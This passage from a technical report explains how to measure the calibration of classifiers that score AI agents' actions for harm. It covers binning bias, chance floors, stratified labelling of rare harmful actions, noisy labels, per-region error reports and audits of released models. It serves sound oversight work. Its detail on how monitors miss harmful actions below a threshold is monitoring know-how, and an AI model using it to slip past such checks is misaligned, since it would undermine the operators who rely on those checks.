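If the scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average of s(1 − s) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and the expected squared error is K/(6n). With 15 bins and 500 items, this is 0.005, and its square root is about 0.07. The ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, would average about 0.054, so an ECE of 0.05 on such a sample would not be evidence of miscalibration.

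When positives are rare, the chance error shrinks in absolute terms but grows relative to the base rate. If a bin has m items and a true rate p, its positive rate has a standard deviation of about √(p/m). Divided by p, this is 1/√(pm), where pm is the expected number of positives in the bin. The relative precision therefore depends on how many positives a bin contains, regardless of the number of negatives. With a base rate of 0.5%, a bin of 1,000 items has 5 expected positives, and chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about 0.0018, a third of the base rate.

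If such a bin contains no positives, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the probability of drawing 1,000 negatives in a row is 0.997^1000, or about 5%.

Wide bins have the opposite bias, because errors cancel inside them, as in the low-score example. Roelofs and colleagues found that binned ECE can be above or below the true error, depending on which effect is larger. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

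No formula removes the bias completely. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *V-ECE* even for a classifier that always returns 0.5. If the true fraction of positives is θ, this classifier's calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. The probability of each possible set of n labels is a polynomial in θ, so the average value of any estimate computed from those labels is also a polynomial in θ. Because |θ − 0.5| has a kink at 0.5, it is not a polynomial, so no estimate can be right on average for every θ.

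### Simulating the chance floor

The chance floor is the ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would still show on a sample of the given size. The formula above is exact only for squared gaps and equally full bins. A short simulation works for any scores and any bins:

1. Keep the scores of the labelled items and set the real labels aside.
2. Give each item an artificial label that is positive with a probability equal to its score.
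3. Compute the ECE from the scores and the artificial labels, using the same bins as for the real labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times.

The average of the simulated ECEs is the chance floor. If the ECE on the real labels is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the analyst can reject perfect calibration at the 5% level. The simulation needs no extra labels, and because it uses the real scores, it accounts for how rare positives should be.

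For the three scores in the examples, the floor can be calculated directly. The table compares it with the ECE that each set of bins would give with unlimited labels:

| Bins | ECE, low-score example | ECE, tail example | Chance floor with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal-width | 0 | 0.003 | 0.0010 |
| 2 equal-mass | 0.003 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.003 | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |
| 100 equal-mass | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.0049 |

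With 100 equal-mass bins, the floor is higher than the error the analyst is looking for, so adding bins helps only while each bin still contains enough positives. The tail check instead isolates the high scores without dividing the low ones into tiny groups.

Subtracting the floor from the measured ECE overcorrects. In the tail example with ten equal-mass bins, an analyst with 10,000 labels would measure an ECE of about 0.0031 on average. Subtracting the floor of 0.0018 would leave 0.0013, less than half the exact error of 0.003. Chance inflates the absolute gap most where the true gap is zero. In a bin with a large true gap, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it. Roelofs and colleagues likewise found that the bias increased as the true error decreased.

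The floor also depends on how many labelled actions the region contains. With ten equal-mass bins and the same mix of scores, it is 0.0018 for 10,000 actions and about 0.0053 for 1,000. The classifier will therefore usually appear worse calibrated on a new agent with little labelled traffic than on a familiar one, even if it is perfectly calibrated on both.

### How much equal-mass bins reduce the bias

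Measuring the bias of an estimate requires knowing the true error, which is unknown for real data, so Roelofs and colleagues used simulation. They took ten public sets of scores from image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections. For each set, they fitted a smooth distribution of scores and a smooth curve for the true rate at each score, which let them calculate the true error. They then drew 1,000 artificial samples at each of several sample sizes and compared the average 15-bin estimate with the true error.

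Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators they tested. The advantage was clearest on the two datasets where the scores were most crowded, and smaller but still consistent on the third, ImageNet. The scores were top-label confidences, so they crowded near 1 and the rare event was a wrong answer. Replacing each score s with 1 − s and swapping the labels turns this into the rare-harm case and leaves every calibration gap the same size. But Roelofs and colleagues left yes/no classification to future work.

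Berta and colleagues provide figures for yes/no classifiers. They used 176 classifiers of tabular data from the CalArena benchmark, with test sets of 947 to 9,632 items. For each classifier they trained a separate model to learn the true rate at each score from real outcomes. They then drew new labels from those rates, so that the true error was known. Its median was 0.012. The full results in their appendix compare the estimates as follows:

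| Estimate | Share of samples where it exceeded the true error | Median ratio to the true error | Total absolute error as a share of the total true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 88% | 1.33 | 34% |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 75% | 1.21 | 28% |
| V-ECE | 27% | 0.84 | 22% |

Switching to equal-mass bins removed only about a third of the typical overestimate. The benchmark's true rates come from a model, which may be rougher than reality, and none of the classifiers scored agent actions.

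Roelofs and colleagues also measured how large an error must be to be detectable. In a simulation with uniform scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, reliably detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500 items, the error had to exceed 10 points. These limits do not apply directly when positives are rare, because the chance error is smaller in absolute terms. But an error of 2 points would be twice a base rate of 1%, so an operator would also need to detect much smaller errors.

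A biased estimate can also lead to a bad choice of recalibration map. Roelofs and colleagues used estimated errors to choose among histogram binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling for each of their ten sets of scores. Using the standard binned ECE led to the map with the lowest true error in three cases, compared with seven for a less biased estimate that they propose.

### Estimates designed to avoid the bias

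Roelofs and colleagues propose an estimate that sets the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more until the positive rate falls from one bin to the next, then uses the last number of bins before the fall. A reasonable classifier's positive rate should rise with its score, so a fall is probably noise. When positives are rare, each bin may hold only a handful of them, and noise can easily cause a fall. The procedure is then likely to stop at a few wide bins, which can average away differences in calibration error within the tail.

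An older correction subtracts the expected chance error from each squared gap. For a bin with n_b items and positive rate r, it subtracts r(1 − r)/(n_b − 1). Suppose the scores in a bin of 1,000 actions predict 5 harmful ones, but 8 are harmful. The squared gap is 0.003² = 0.000009 and the correction is about 0.000008, leaving about 0.000001. On the classifiers of Berta and colleagues, the median ratio of this corrected estimate to the true squared error was 0.97. The correction exists only for squared gaps, and it doesn't account for errors that cancel within a bin.

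V-ECE replaces the bins with a recalibration map and tests that map on items it has not seen. The analyst divides the labelled items into five parts, fits a map g on four of them, and uses it on the fifth only to decide whether each score is too low or too high. The estimate is the average over the held-out items of

(Y − s) if g(s) > s, and (s − Y) if g(s) < s

where Y is the item's label and s its score. In the low-score example, suppose the map correctly finds 0.001 too low and 0.010 too high. The actions scored 0.001 contribute 20 − 5 = 15, those scored 0.010 contribute 49 − 34 = 15, and those scored 0.5 contribute 50 − 50 = 0. Dividing the sum by 10,000 gives the exact error, 0.003. If the map gets the direction wrong at 0.010, that contribution becomes −15 and the estimate drops to 0.

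A bad map can therefore only lower the expected result, so V-ECE does not exceed the true error on average. However, Berta and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, as they did for 83 of their 528 samples, and this can push the average slightly above the true error when that error is tiny. Estimating the map is easier because it requires only the direction of each error, not its size. But with a handful of positives even the direction is uncertain, so a V-ECE near zero on rare positives is weak evidence of good calibration. Reporting V-ECE beside the equal-mass ECE is useful because the two usually err in opposite directions.

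The upward bias matters less when comparing classifiers on the same data. On a yes/no dataset, several estimates that overstate the error gave a more accurate ranking of the eight classifiers than V-ECE did, because an overestimate shared by all eight does not change their order.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate squared calibration error without bins or a fitted map. They sort the items by score, compute the residual Y − s for each, multiply each residual by the next, and average the products. Neighbouring items have almost the same score. If the classifier is calibrated there, their residuals are independent with mean zero, so the product averages zero. If the score is wrong by δ, the product averages about δ². Chatterjee and Barber prove that the expected value never exceeds the true squared error and that, given at least four items,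 it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier. They also prove that it approaches the squared error quickly unless the error jumps erratically between nearby scores. Some such condition is necessary because no estimate can be accurate for every distribution, however large the sample.

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to be useful when positives are rare. Suppose the scores in the low-score example varied slightly so that none were tied. The true squared error is about 0.000009. For a calibrated classifier with those scores, Chatterjee and Barber's variance formula implies that the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.00026, almost thirty times as large. Most of this noise comes from the 100 actions scored near 0.5. Yet if the scores were calibrated, 5,000 actions predicted to include 5 harmful ones would almost never include 20. Such a small error is detectable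 only by averaging over thousands of similar actions, and the estimate loses that averaging because it compares only neighbours.

### Errors relative to the base rate

A small ECE may reflect only a low base rate, as the comparison by Matsubara and colleagues showed. One remedy is to divide the ECE by the base rate. In the low-score example, 0.003/0.0104 is 29%. A classifier that returns 0 for every action gets 100% on this scale, whatever the base rate. Another remedy is to print the predicted and observed numbers of positives for each bin, as in the table at the start of this section, which shows 5 predicted positives and 20 observed.

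Matsubara and colleagues propose a different measure, the test-based calibration error. For each item, a binomial test checks whether the item's score is compatible with the labels in its bin. The measure is the percentage of scores that the tests reject, so it ranges from 0 to 100 at any base rate.

This measure still depends on the bins. In the low-score example with ten equal-width bins, the first bin has 54 harmful actions among 9,900. A true rate of 0.001 would produce about 10 and a true rate of 0.010 about 99, so the test rejects both scores and the measure is 99%, although the ECE is 0. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the same scores would also have 5 + 49 = 54 harmful actions in that bin and get 99%, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. This happens because the bin is too wide to have a single rate. Matsubara and colleagues supply an algorithm that chooses bins to estimate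 the rates as accurately as possible, within limits on bin size. Rejection also depends on the number of labels, so a region with more labels can get a worse result for the same error.

### Tied and rounded scores

Equal-mass binning cuts the sorted list of scores at fixed positions, and a cut may fall in the middle of a group of identical scores. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) ran into this problem with Jev, the commercial typed decision model. They asked Jev whether a document supported each of 495 claims that people had labelled. Jev returned its probabilities with two decimals, and 86 of them were exactly 0. Ten equal-mass bins hold about 50 claims each, so the lowest bin took 50 of these zeros and the next bin took the other 36 along with some higher scores.

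Which 50 claims land in the lowest bin depends only on how the software orders ties. Reordering the file can therefore change the positive rates in both bins, and with them the ECE, without any change to the classifier. The ECE also varied with the number of bins, from 0.099 with ten to 0.107 with fifteen. Do Rosario and Atef still preferred equal-mass bins because Jev's probabilities clustered at 0 and 1, which would have left most equal-width bins empty. About 60% of the claims were supported, so positives were not rare in this test.

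Rounding scores does more damage when positives are rare. Suppose a classifier correctly scores every action at 0.004, but its interface returns only two decimals. The operator receives 0.00 for every action, which implies no chance of harm, and measures an ECE of 0.004, equal to the whole base rate. This error comes entirely from rounding. An operator who wants to use thresholds below 1% needs at least three or four decimals from the vendor.

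Measures based on logarithms are even more sensitive, because a positive with a score of exactly 0 has an infinite loss. Analysts therefore replace the zeros with a small constant, and the choice of constant can largely determine the result. The average log loss that do Rosario and Atef found was 1.133, and 62% of it came from ten claims that Jev had scored as certain and got wrong. With a constant of 0.005, the largest value that could round to zero, the loss was 0.544.

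Ties can also change how models rank. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared Jev with 19 language models on labeling texts by emotion, ideology and similar categories. The language models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, while Jev returned a probability for each category. With 15 equal-width bins, the median ECE over 15 tasks was 0.157 for Jev, 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. With equal-mass bins, the three Claude models' lead shrank, and Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev. Opus 5 stayed ahead of Jev under every binning that Ibrahim and Zaki tried.

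Splitting ties may explain part of this. Suppose a model states 85% confidence for 200 of a task's 500 texts and is right on 85% of those 200. In a single equal-width bin, chance produces an average gap of about 0.02 for this group. Fifteen equal-mass bins hold about 33 texts each, so they split the group into roughly six bins, which raises the average chance gap to about 0.05 even though the scores are identical. Chance error may also account for much of the Claude models' ECE under equal-width bins, since no task had more than 500 texts and the floor for uniform scores at that size is 0.054. The real floors depend on how the stated confidences were distributed.

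An analyst can avoid these problems by always putting identical scores in the same bin. Berta and colleagues do this by merging bins whose quantile edges coincide, which makes some bins larger than others. Two-decimal scores have at most 101 different values, so the analyst can also start with one bin per value and merge neighbours until each bin has enough expected positives.

### A tiny ECE beside a weak ranking

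When positives are rare, a classifier can also easily have a very low ECE and still be of limited use. Suppose 200 of 10,000 actions are harmful. After recalibration, a classifier gives a score of 0.2 to 400 actions, of which 80 are harmful, and a score of 0.0125 to the other 9,600, of which 120 are harmful. Each score equals the fraction of harmful actions in its group, so the ECE is 0.

The average precision is only about 0.09, though this is well above the 0.02 of a random ranking. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 finds 40% of the harmful actions at a precision of 20%, and finding the other 60% requires flagging everything, at a precision of 2%, so the average precision is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.092. An operator with a threshold of 0.1 would escalate 320 harmless actions and still miss 120 of the 200 harmful ones.

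Isotonic regression easily produces such results because it replaces the scores in each merged group with that group's positive rate. Every group therefore has a gap of zero on the items used to fit the regression, however poorly the original scores ranked the actions. To check whether the new scores are calibrated, the analyst needs labels that were kept out of the fit.

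## How to define regions, label them and report an error for each

The chance floor and the tail check both apply to a single set of labelled actions. An operator running several agents and tools first has to decide which actions to group together, then label enough actions in each group to measure its calibration error.

### Naming the regions before looking at results

An operator about to deploy a new agent might list five regions: the maker's test data, the familiar agents, the new agent, a new type of tool and a new period. Including the maker's test data lets the operator check the measurement itself. If the maker reports good calibration on that data and the operator finds a gap of 0.05, the cause is probably the operator's setup, such as a different input format or truncated logs. Regions may overlap, for example when the new agent calls the new type of tool, but their totals should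 then not be added together.

The operator should write down the list of regions and the number of bins before seeing any labels, as it should with the threshold in the tail check, and for the same reason. A region's definition can use anything known when the classifier scores the action, but not the outcome. In a region defined as "runs that ended in an incident", harmful actions are common by construction, so even a calibrated classifier's scores would look too low.

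Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, tested image models that detect 13 findings, such as fluid in the lungs. They defined regions using a text classifier that estimated how likely each finding was from notes written before the current admission. They split the test images by this estimate into a lowest quarter, a middle half and a highest quarter. The equal-mass calibration error was larger in the highest quarter than in the lowest for 12 of the 13 findings. For lung opacity, it was 0.055 in the highest quarter and 0.014 in the lowest. Some of this difference may only reflect different base rates.

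The false alarm rate at a single threshold also varied by region. For an enlarged heart, a threshold chosen to give 5% overall gave 0.7% in the lowest quarter and 14.3% in the highest.

### Sampling when harmful actions are rare

Suppose the new agent has taken 100,000 actions, 500 (0.5%) of them harmful, and the operator can label only 1,000 actions. A random sample of that size will contain about 5 harmful actions. With exactly 5, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 0.16% to 1.2%. The sample will also include only about 10 of the 1,000 highest-scored actions, too few to check the scores near a typical threshold.

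Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Here the operator could label 500 of the 1,000 highest-scored actions and 500 of the other 99,000. Each labelled action's sampling weight is the number of actions it represents, which is 1,000/500 = 2 in the high stratum and 99,000/500 = 198 in the low one.

If 300 of the 500 harmful actions are in the high stratum, the operator will find about 150 of them. The estimated harm rate among the high-scored actions is then 30%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. But the low stratum has only 200 harmful actions among 99,000, so its 500 labels will include about one. Each positive in the low sample counts as 198 harmful actions in the estimate, so the estimated base rate is 0.30% with no positives, 0.50% with one and 0.70% with two. The probabilities of these outcomes are about 36%, 37%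 and 19%.

The standard error of the base rate is therefore 0.20 percentage points, only slightly lower than the 0.22 from a random sample. The stratified sample contains thirty times as many positives, but nearly all of them are in the part of the traffic that contributes least to the uncertainty. An operator who cared only about the base rate would label about 90 actions in the high stratum and 910 in the low one, which would reduce the standard error to 0.15 points.

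A third stratum can serve both purposes. Suppose 150 of the 200 lower-scored harmful actions are among the 9,000 actions ranked just below the top 1,000. With 300 labels in the top 1,000, 350 in the next 9,000 and 350 in the rest, the standard error falls to 0.13 points, and the top stratum still yields about 90 positives.

Ignoring the weights makes the measured calibration error unreliable. Wang and colleagues also built a test set with one negative for every positive, matched on the probability estimated from the notes. The calibration error for fluid in the lungs was 0.178 on this set, compared with 0.012 on the original images. They suggest that the matched negatives are hard cases, but raising the base rate to 50% would produce a large error even with ordinary negatives. An operator who labels equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions and ignores the weights creates the same label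 shift.

### Equal-mass bins for a weighted sample

With weights w, labels y and scores s, the positive rate and mean score in a bin are

positive rate = Σwy / Σw  and  mean score = Σws / Σw

Equal-mass bins should now hold equal shares of the traffic, which are no longer equal numbers of labels. Wang and colleagues give the rule for K bins: choose the edges so that the weights in each bin add up to 1/K of the total weight. The calibration error is then

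ECE = (1/K) Σ_b |Σ w(y − s) / Σ w|

where the inner sums run over the labelled items in bin b. Their weights had another purpose, which was to estimate how the models would perform if a patient's history carried no information about the finding. The arithmetic is the same for sampling weights.

In the two-stratum example, each of ten bins should represent 10,000 actions. The top bin contains all 500 labels from the high stratum and about 45 from the low one. If 150 of the high-stratum labels and one of the low-stratum labels are positive, the weighted rate is (150 × 2 + 198) / (500 × 2 + 45 × 198) = 5.0%. If that one low-stratum label were negative, the rate would be 3.0%. Ignoring the weights would give 151/545, or 28%.

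The software may define bins differently. Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics* applies the weights to the rates and to each bin's share of the total, but cuts the bins so that each holds the same number of labelled items. In the example, five of ten bins would then cover the top 1% of the traffic and the other five the remaining 99%. These bins show more detail in the tail, where the labels are, but their ECE isn't comparable with one from bins of equal traffic. The default of 40 bins is also far too many for a region with few positives.

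An operator who has logged every score can set the bin edges at the quantiles of all 100,000 scores, which requires no labels. However the edges are set, a bin that holds a tenth of the traffic averages the highest scores with lower ones, so the separate check above the threshold is still necessary.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

When positives are rare, even a small rate of false positives among the labels can outweigh the true ones. Let a be the probability that a labeller marks a harmless action as harmful, and b the probability that the labeller marks a harmful action as harmful. If these probabilities don't depend on the score, then at any score

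observed positive rate = a + (b − a) × true positive rate

If the labeller marks 1% of harmless actions (a) and 90% of harmful actions (b) as harmful, and the base rate is 0.5%, it marks 1.45% of all actions as harmful. More than two thirds of those are harmless. Measured against these labels, a perfectly calibrated classifier would seem to understate the risk by a factor of almost three.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) inverts the formula by replacing each label A, which is 0 or 1, with (A − a)/(b − a). The corrected labels average to the true rate, here (1.45% − 1%)/0.89 = 0.5%. However, the correction is sensitive to a when positives are rare. If the operator took a to be 1.2% instead of 1%, the corrected base rate would be 0.28%.

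Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't remove the bias. If three people err independently, taking their majority vote cuts the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The vote helps much less if all three follow the same ambiguous guideline. Hanada and Futami prove that three labellers' responses are enough to estimate each one's a and b without knowing the truth, provided their errors are independent and at least one labeller is known to mark positives more often than negatives.

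They also show that wrong labels can make calibration appear to improve when it has worsened. They took photographs that three people had each classified as showing an animal or a vehicle, and adjusted a model's scores to match the average human label. The ECE measured with those labels fell from 0.028 to 0.0045, but the ECE measured with the dataset's reference labels rose.

If a large language model does the labelling, its errors are likely to depend on the classifier's score, because both models may wrongly flag the same harmless commands. Suppose 30% of the actions scored 0.5 are harmful, and the labelling model catches all of them but also marks two sevenths of the harmless ones as harmful. The observed rate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, so the classifier appears perfectly calibrated at that score. Hanada and Futami's correction assumes that labelling errors don't depend on the score.

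It is safer to use the labelling model to define the strata. Suppose it flags 1,000 of the 100,000 actions. People then label 500 flagged actions and 500 others without seeing the labelling model's output or the classifier's score. As before, each flagged action in the sample has a weight of 2 and each of the others has a weight of 198. The labelling model's mistakes now make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

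### Intervals when actions come in runs

Actions from the same run share a task, an environment and often a mistake. An agent that misreads its permissions may take ten harmful actions in a row, and ten labels on them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If every run contributes m labelled actions and the correlation between two of them is ρ, the variance of an average grows by a factor of

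1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 runs, 20 labels per run and a correlation of 0.2 between labels from the same run, the variance is 4.8 times what it would be if the labels were independent. The 1,000 labels are then equivalent to about 208 independent ones, and the standard errors are more than twice as large as the usual formula implies.

A bootstrap that resamples whole runs takes this into account:

1. Draw runs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample.
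2. Keep all the labelled actions in each drawn run, along with their weights.
3. Cut the bins again and recompute every figure in the report.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each figure as its 95% interval.

If the agent attempted the same task several times, the analyst should resample tasks instead, since attempts at the same task resemble one another. The chance floor needs a similar adjustment, because simulating labels independently makes it too low. When there are many runs, labelling one action per run avoids most of these problems.

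Wang and colleagues resampled positives and negatives separately, so the base rate was the same in every resample. This suits AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, but for a signed gap it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, variation in the number of positives.

The bootstrap also fails in a bin without positives, because its resamples can't contain any either. Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) limits work there. If k of n actions in a bin are harmful, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the harm rate at which the probability of k or fewer harmful actions is 5%. With no harmful actions, this limit falls below 5% at 59 labels and below 0.5% at 598. These limits assume independent labels with equal weights, so in a stratified sample they apply within one stratum. In the low stratum above, one positive among 500 labels gives a two-sided 95% interval of 0.005% to 1.1%, or 5 to 1,100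 harmful actions.

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (Liu, Ma and Tafazolli, 2026) uses exact limits to decide which actions an AI agent may take in a simulated mobile network, such as putting a radio cell to sleep. The method sorts actions by class and score bin and computes an upper limit on the unsafe rate in each bin. Within a class, it raises any limit that is lower than the limit for a lower-scoring bin. The system approves an action only if the limit for its bin is within the budget for its class, which by default is 20%, 10% or 5% for low-, medium- and high-risk classes. In one of the paper's two fits, this rule blocked all high-risk actions.

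Liu and colleagues checked the limits on runs they had not used to compute them. They scored each run in two stages, before and after the system gathered more evidence. At each stage, the unsafe rate exceeded the limit in one bin, at 16% of 100 observations against a limit of 13.2%. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, a result this high would occur with probability 0.238, so the excess is weak evidence that the limit was wrong. They warn that dependence within a run can break the guarantee, and they didn't correct for the number of bins.

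### A report for three regions

The following table shows an example of a finished report, with invented data. The labelled actions are a random sample from each region, with no two from the same run. The operator escalates actions scored 0.3 or higher.

| | Familiar agents | New agent | New tool type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled actions | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmful | 112 | 40 | 4 |
| Base rate | 1.12% | 2.00% | 0.80% |
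| Mean score | 0.0120 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Signed gap | +0.0008 | −0.0080 | +0.0040 |
| ECE, 5 equal-mass bins | 0.0010 | 0.0082 | 0.0086 |
| 95% interval for the ECE | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.014 | 0.003 to 0.018 |
| Chance floor | 0.0013 | 0.0029 | 0.0053 |
| Actions above the threshold | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Harmful there, predicted / found | 60 / 57 | 12 / 15 | 3 / 1 |
| Signed gap there | +0.03 | −0.15 | +0.40 |

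The number of harmful actions limits how well the error in each column can be estimated. The familiar agents have 112, which is enough for a useful estimate, but the new tool type has only 4. The mean score is the same in every column even though the base rates differ, so the classifier's scores don't reflect the new agent's higher rate of harmful actions. The scores predict 24 harmful actions for that agent, but 40 were labeled harmful.

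For the new agent, the signed gap and the ECE are almost equal in size, which means nearly all the bins err in the same direction. The familiar agents show no sign of miscalibration, since their ECE is below the chance floor. The new agent's ECE is almost three times the floor, far more than chance would explain. The new tool type has the highest ECE of the three, 0.0086, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would reach that value in about 12% of samples of this size.

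None of the ECE intervals includes zero, even for the familiar agents, but this isn't evidence of miscalibration. ECE can't be negative, and noise inflates it even before resampling adds more. The floor is the right comparison for the ECE, while the signed gap can be compared with zero.

The last rows need exact confidence limits. For the new agent, 15 harmful actions out of 20 give an interval of 51% to 91%, which includes the predicted 60%. The problem is below the threshold, where the scores predict 12 harmful actions but the labels show 25, so about twice as many harmful actions pass without review as the scores imply. The gap of +0.40 for the new tool type comes from only five actions, which give an interval of 0.5% to 72%. The operator should label more of that tool's high-scored actions before drawing a conclusion.

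A single summary figure omits much of this. The new tool type has the highest ECE but the weakest evidence of miscalibration. The maximum ECE over regions tends to come from a small region, so it needs to be reported with that region's number of positives and chance floor.

The unweighted mean of the three ECEs is 0.0059. This mean is useful to an operator who expects the regions to become equally important, but it would change if the operator listed every familiar agent as a separate region. If the three regions make up 94%, 5% and 1% of the traffic, the traffic-weighted mean is 0.0014, and the new agent's error has little effect on it.

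### How fine the regions should be

Errors can cancel within a region just as they do in the pooled figure, so smaller regions can reveal more of them. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kelly and Smyth, 2023) gives the example of a heart disease model that looks well calibrated overall but whose error varies with the patient's age. An operator who didn't think to divide the patients by age would miss this.

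Named regions can also hide errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar examined a language model's predictions of which of two answers people prefer, using a dataset already divided into questions about helpfulness and questions about harmlessness. Their method found regions with larger errors, in opposite directions, that this division didn't reveal.

Fine regions make calibration errors harder to detect because each one contains fewer positives. If the operator divides the new agent's 40 harmful actions among ten tool types, each type has about 4. With 4 harmful actions among 200, the 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 0.55% to 5.0%, so only a large error would be detectable. Testing more regions also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent regions and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one is 64%.

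The simplest remedy is to merge small regions until each is expected to contain, say, 20 positives. The operator should choose which regions to merge based on what the tools do, before seeing the labels. Merging regions afterwards because their error rates are similar would make the differences between the merged regions look more certain than they are. Merging also lets some overestimates and underestimates cancel out again, so it suits tools with similar risks, such as two database clients.

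Kernel smoothing replaces hard borders with gradual ones. For each action x, it averages the difference between label and score over all labelled actions, giving more weight to those that resemble x:

local error at x = Σ K(x, x_i)(y_i − s_i) / Σ K(x, x_i)

where K(x, x_i) is close to 1 for very similar actions and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. In Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, the comparison is restricted to items in the same score bin. They tested a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the bin with the smallest overall error, the gap was 0.0061, but the absolute local errors averaged 0.0411.

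Part of that difference may be noise, as with ECE in small bins. If a neighbourhood contains only the action itself, the local error is the distance between its score and its label of 0 or 1, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the variance of the smoothed error is at most a constant divided by the sum of the weights in the neighbourhood, and they penalize neighbourhoods that become too small. But smoothing doesn't add positives, so at a base rate of 0.5%, a neighbourhood equivalent to 200 actions still contains only one harmful action on average.

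Multicalibration is meant to correct scores for many overlapping groups at once instead of measuring each group separately. *MCGrad* (2025) does this with boosted decision trees that take the score and the item's features as inputs, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. This lets groups share labels, which helps when each has few positives. But the correction can only be fitted to groups that occur in the labelled data, and checking it on a new agent still requires labels from that agent.

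Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 regions each test needs a p-value below 0.25% instead of 5%. Wang and colleagues applied it to their AUROC comparisons across 13 findings. In the invented report, the new agent's calibration error would still be significant after the correction, since the 40 harmful actions found are almost four standard deviations above the 24 predicted. But the correction also makes moderate errors in small regions harder to detect, which is a reason to keep the list of regions short.

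An operator can still look for regions nobody thought of by splitting the labelled runs in half. The analyst searches one half freely, writes down the few regions with the largest errors, and tests only those on the other half. With 40 harmful actions, each half has about 20, so a region that contains a quarter of the harmful actions would be tested on about five of them.

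## Audits of released classifiers, task by task

Four audits published in 2026 measured the calibration of models as released, on tasks ranging from sorting support tickets to vetting an agent's plans. Each task or type of question can serve as a region. Most figures use top-label confidence, so positives (correct answers) are common. Rare positives appear mainly in the yes/no questions of the Jev audit.

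### Laya's error by type of question

Khan and Misri tested the English release of Laya on 1,065 questions about support tickets, hardware failures, customer sentiment and similar subjects. A language model wrote each text to fit a given label, then labelled the text without seeing that label. Khan and Misri dropped items whose two labels disagreed. They grouped the questions by type and number of options, as Laya's temperature table does, and used ten equal-width bins.

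| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap | ECE | ECE exceeded by chance in 5% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | −0.054 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Choice, 12 options | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.036 |
| Rating, 3 to 5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 0.667 | +0.083 | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Yes/no | 25 | 96.0% | 0.843 | −0.117 | 0.154 | 0.195 |

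Only the 12-option group has an error far beyond chance. The software replaces this group's stored temperature with 0.5, which still pushes confidence towards 1. Laya gave 184 of the 270 answers a confidence of at least 0.99, and 82.1% of those 184 were right. The error in the largest group barely exceeds its chance limit, and the errors in the two small groups are consistent with perfect calibration.

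The pooled ECE is 0.073, because errors in the two large groups run in opposite directions and partly cancel. Khan and Misri compare it with 0.143, the unweighted average of the four ECEs. That comparison overstates the cancellation, since the unweighted average counts 25 yes/no questions as much as 681 choices. Weighted by size, the four ECEs average 0.107, so pooling hides about a third of the error. The rest of the gap between 0.073 and 0.143 comes from the extra weight on the two small groups, whose ECEs may be mostly noise.

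The choice of bins mattered less. The plain average stayed between 0.133 and 0.156 with 5, 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with 10 equal-mass bins. The original scores did worse than both recalibrated versions under all five binning rules.

The questions came from seven test sets, which resemble regions more closely than the question types do. The ECE ranged from 0.058 on questions in 12 languages to 0.214 on support topics, and it was above the pooled figure in six of the seven sets. Laya was under-confident by 0.167 on hardware failures and by 0.070 on sentiment, although both use questions with three to five options. Among the languages, the signed gap ranged from −0.22 for Japanese to +0.15 for Arabic. With about 27 questions per language, the standard error is roughly 0.09, so chance probably explains some of that spread.

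When Khan and Misri rewrote the texts of four sets in capital letters, accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and the average ECE over groups rose from 0.170 to 0.260.

This audit's method can be applied to regions such as agents or periods, but its error sizes don't carry over. Laya's large error occurs in a group that has its own entry in the temperature table, and no such table exists for agents. The only yes/no group has 25 questions, and Laya answered 24 correctly. Dropping the items with conflicting labels probably also removed hard cases, so Laya may be more over-confident on real tickets.

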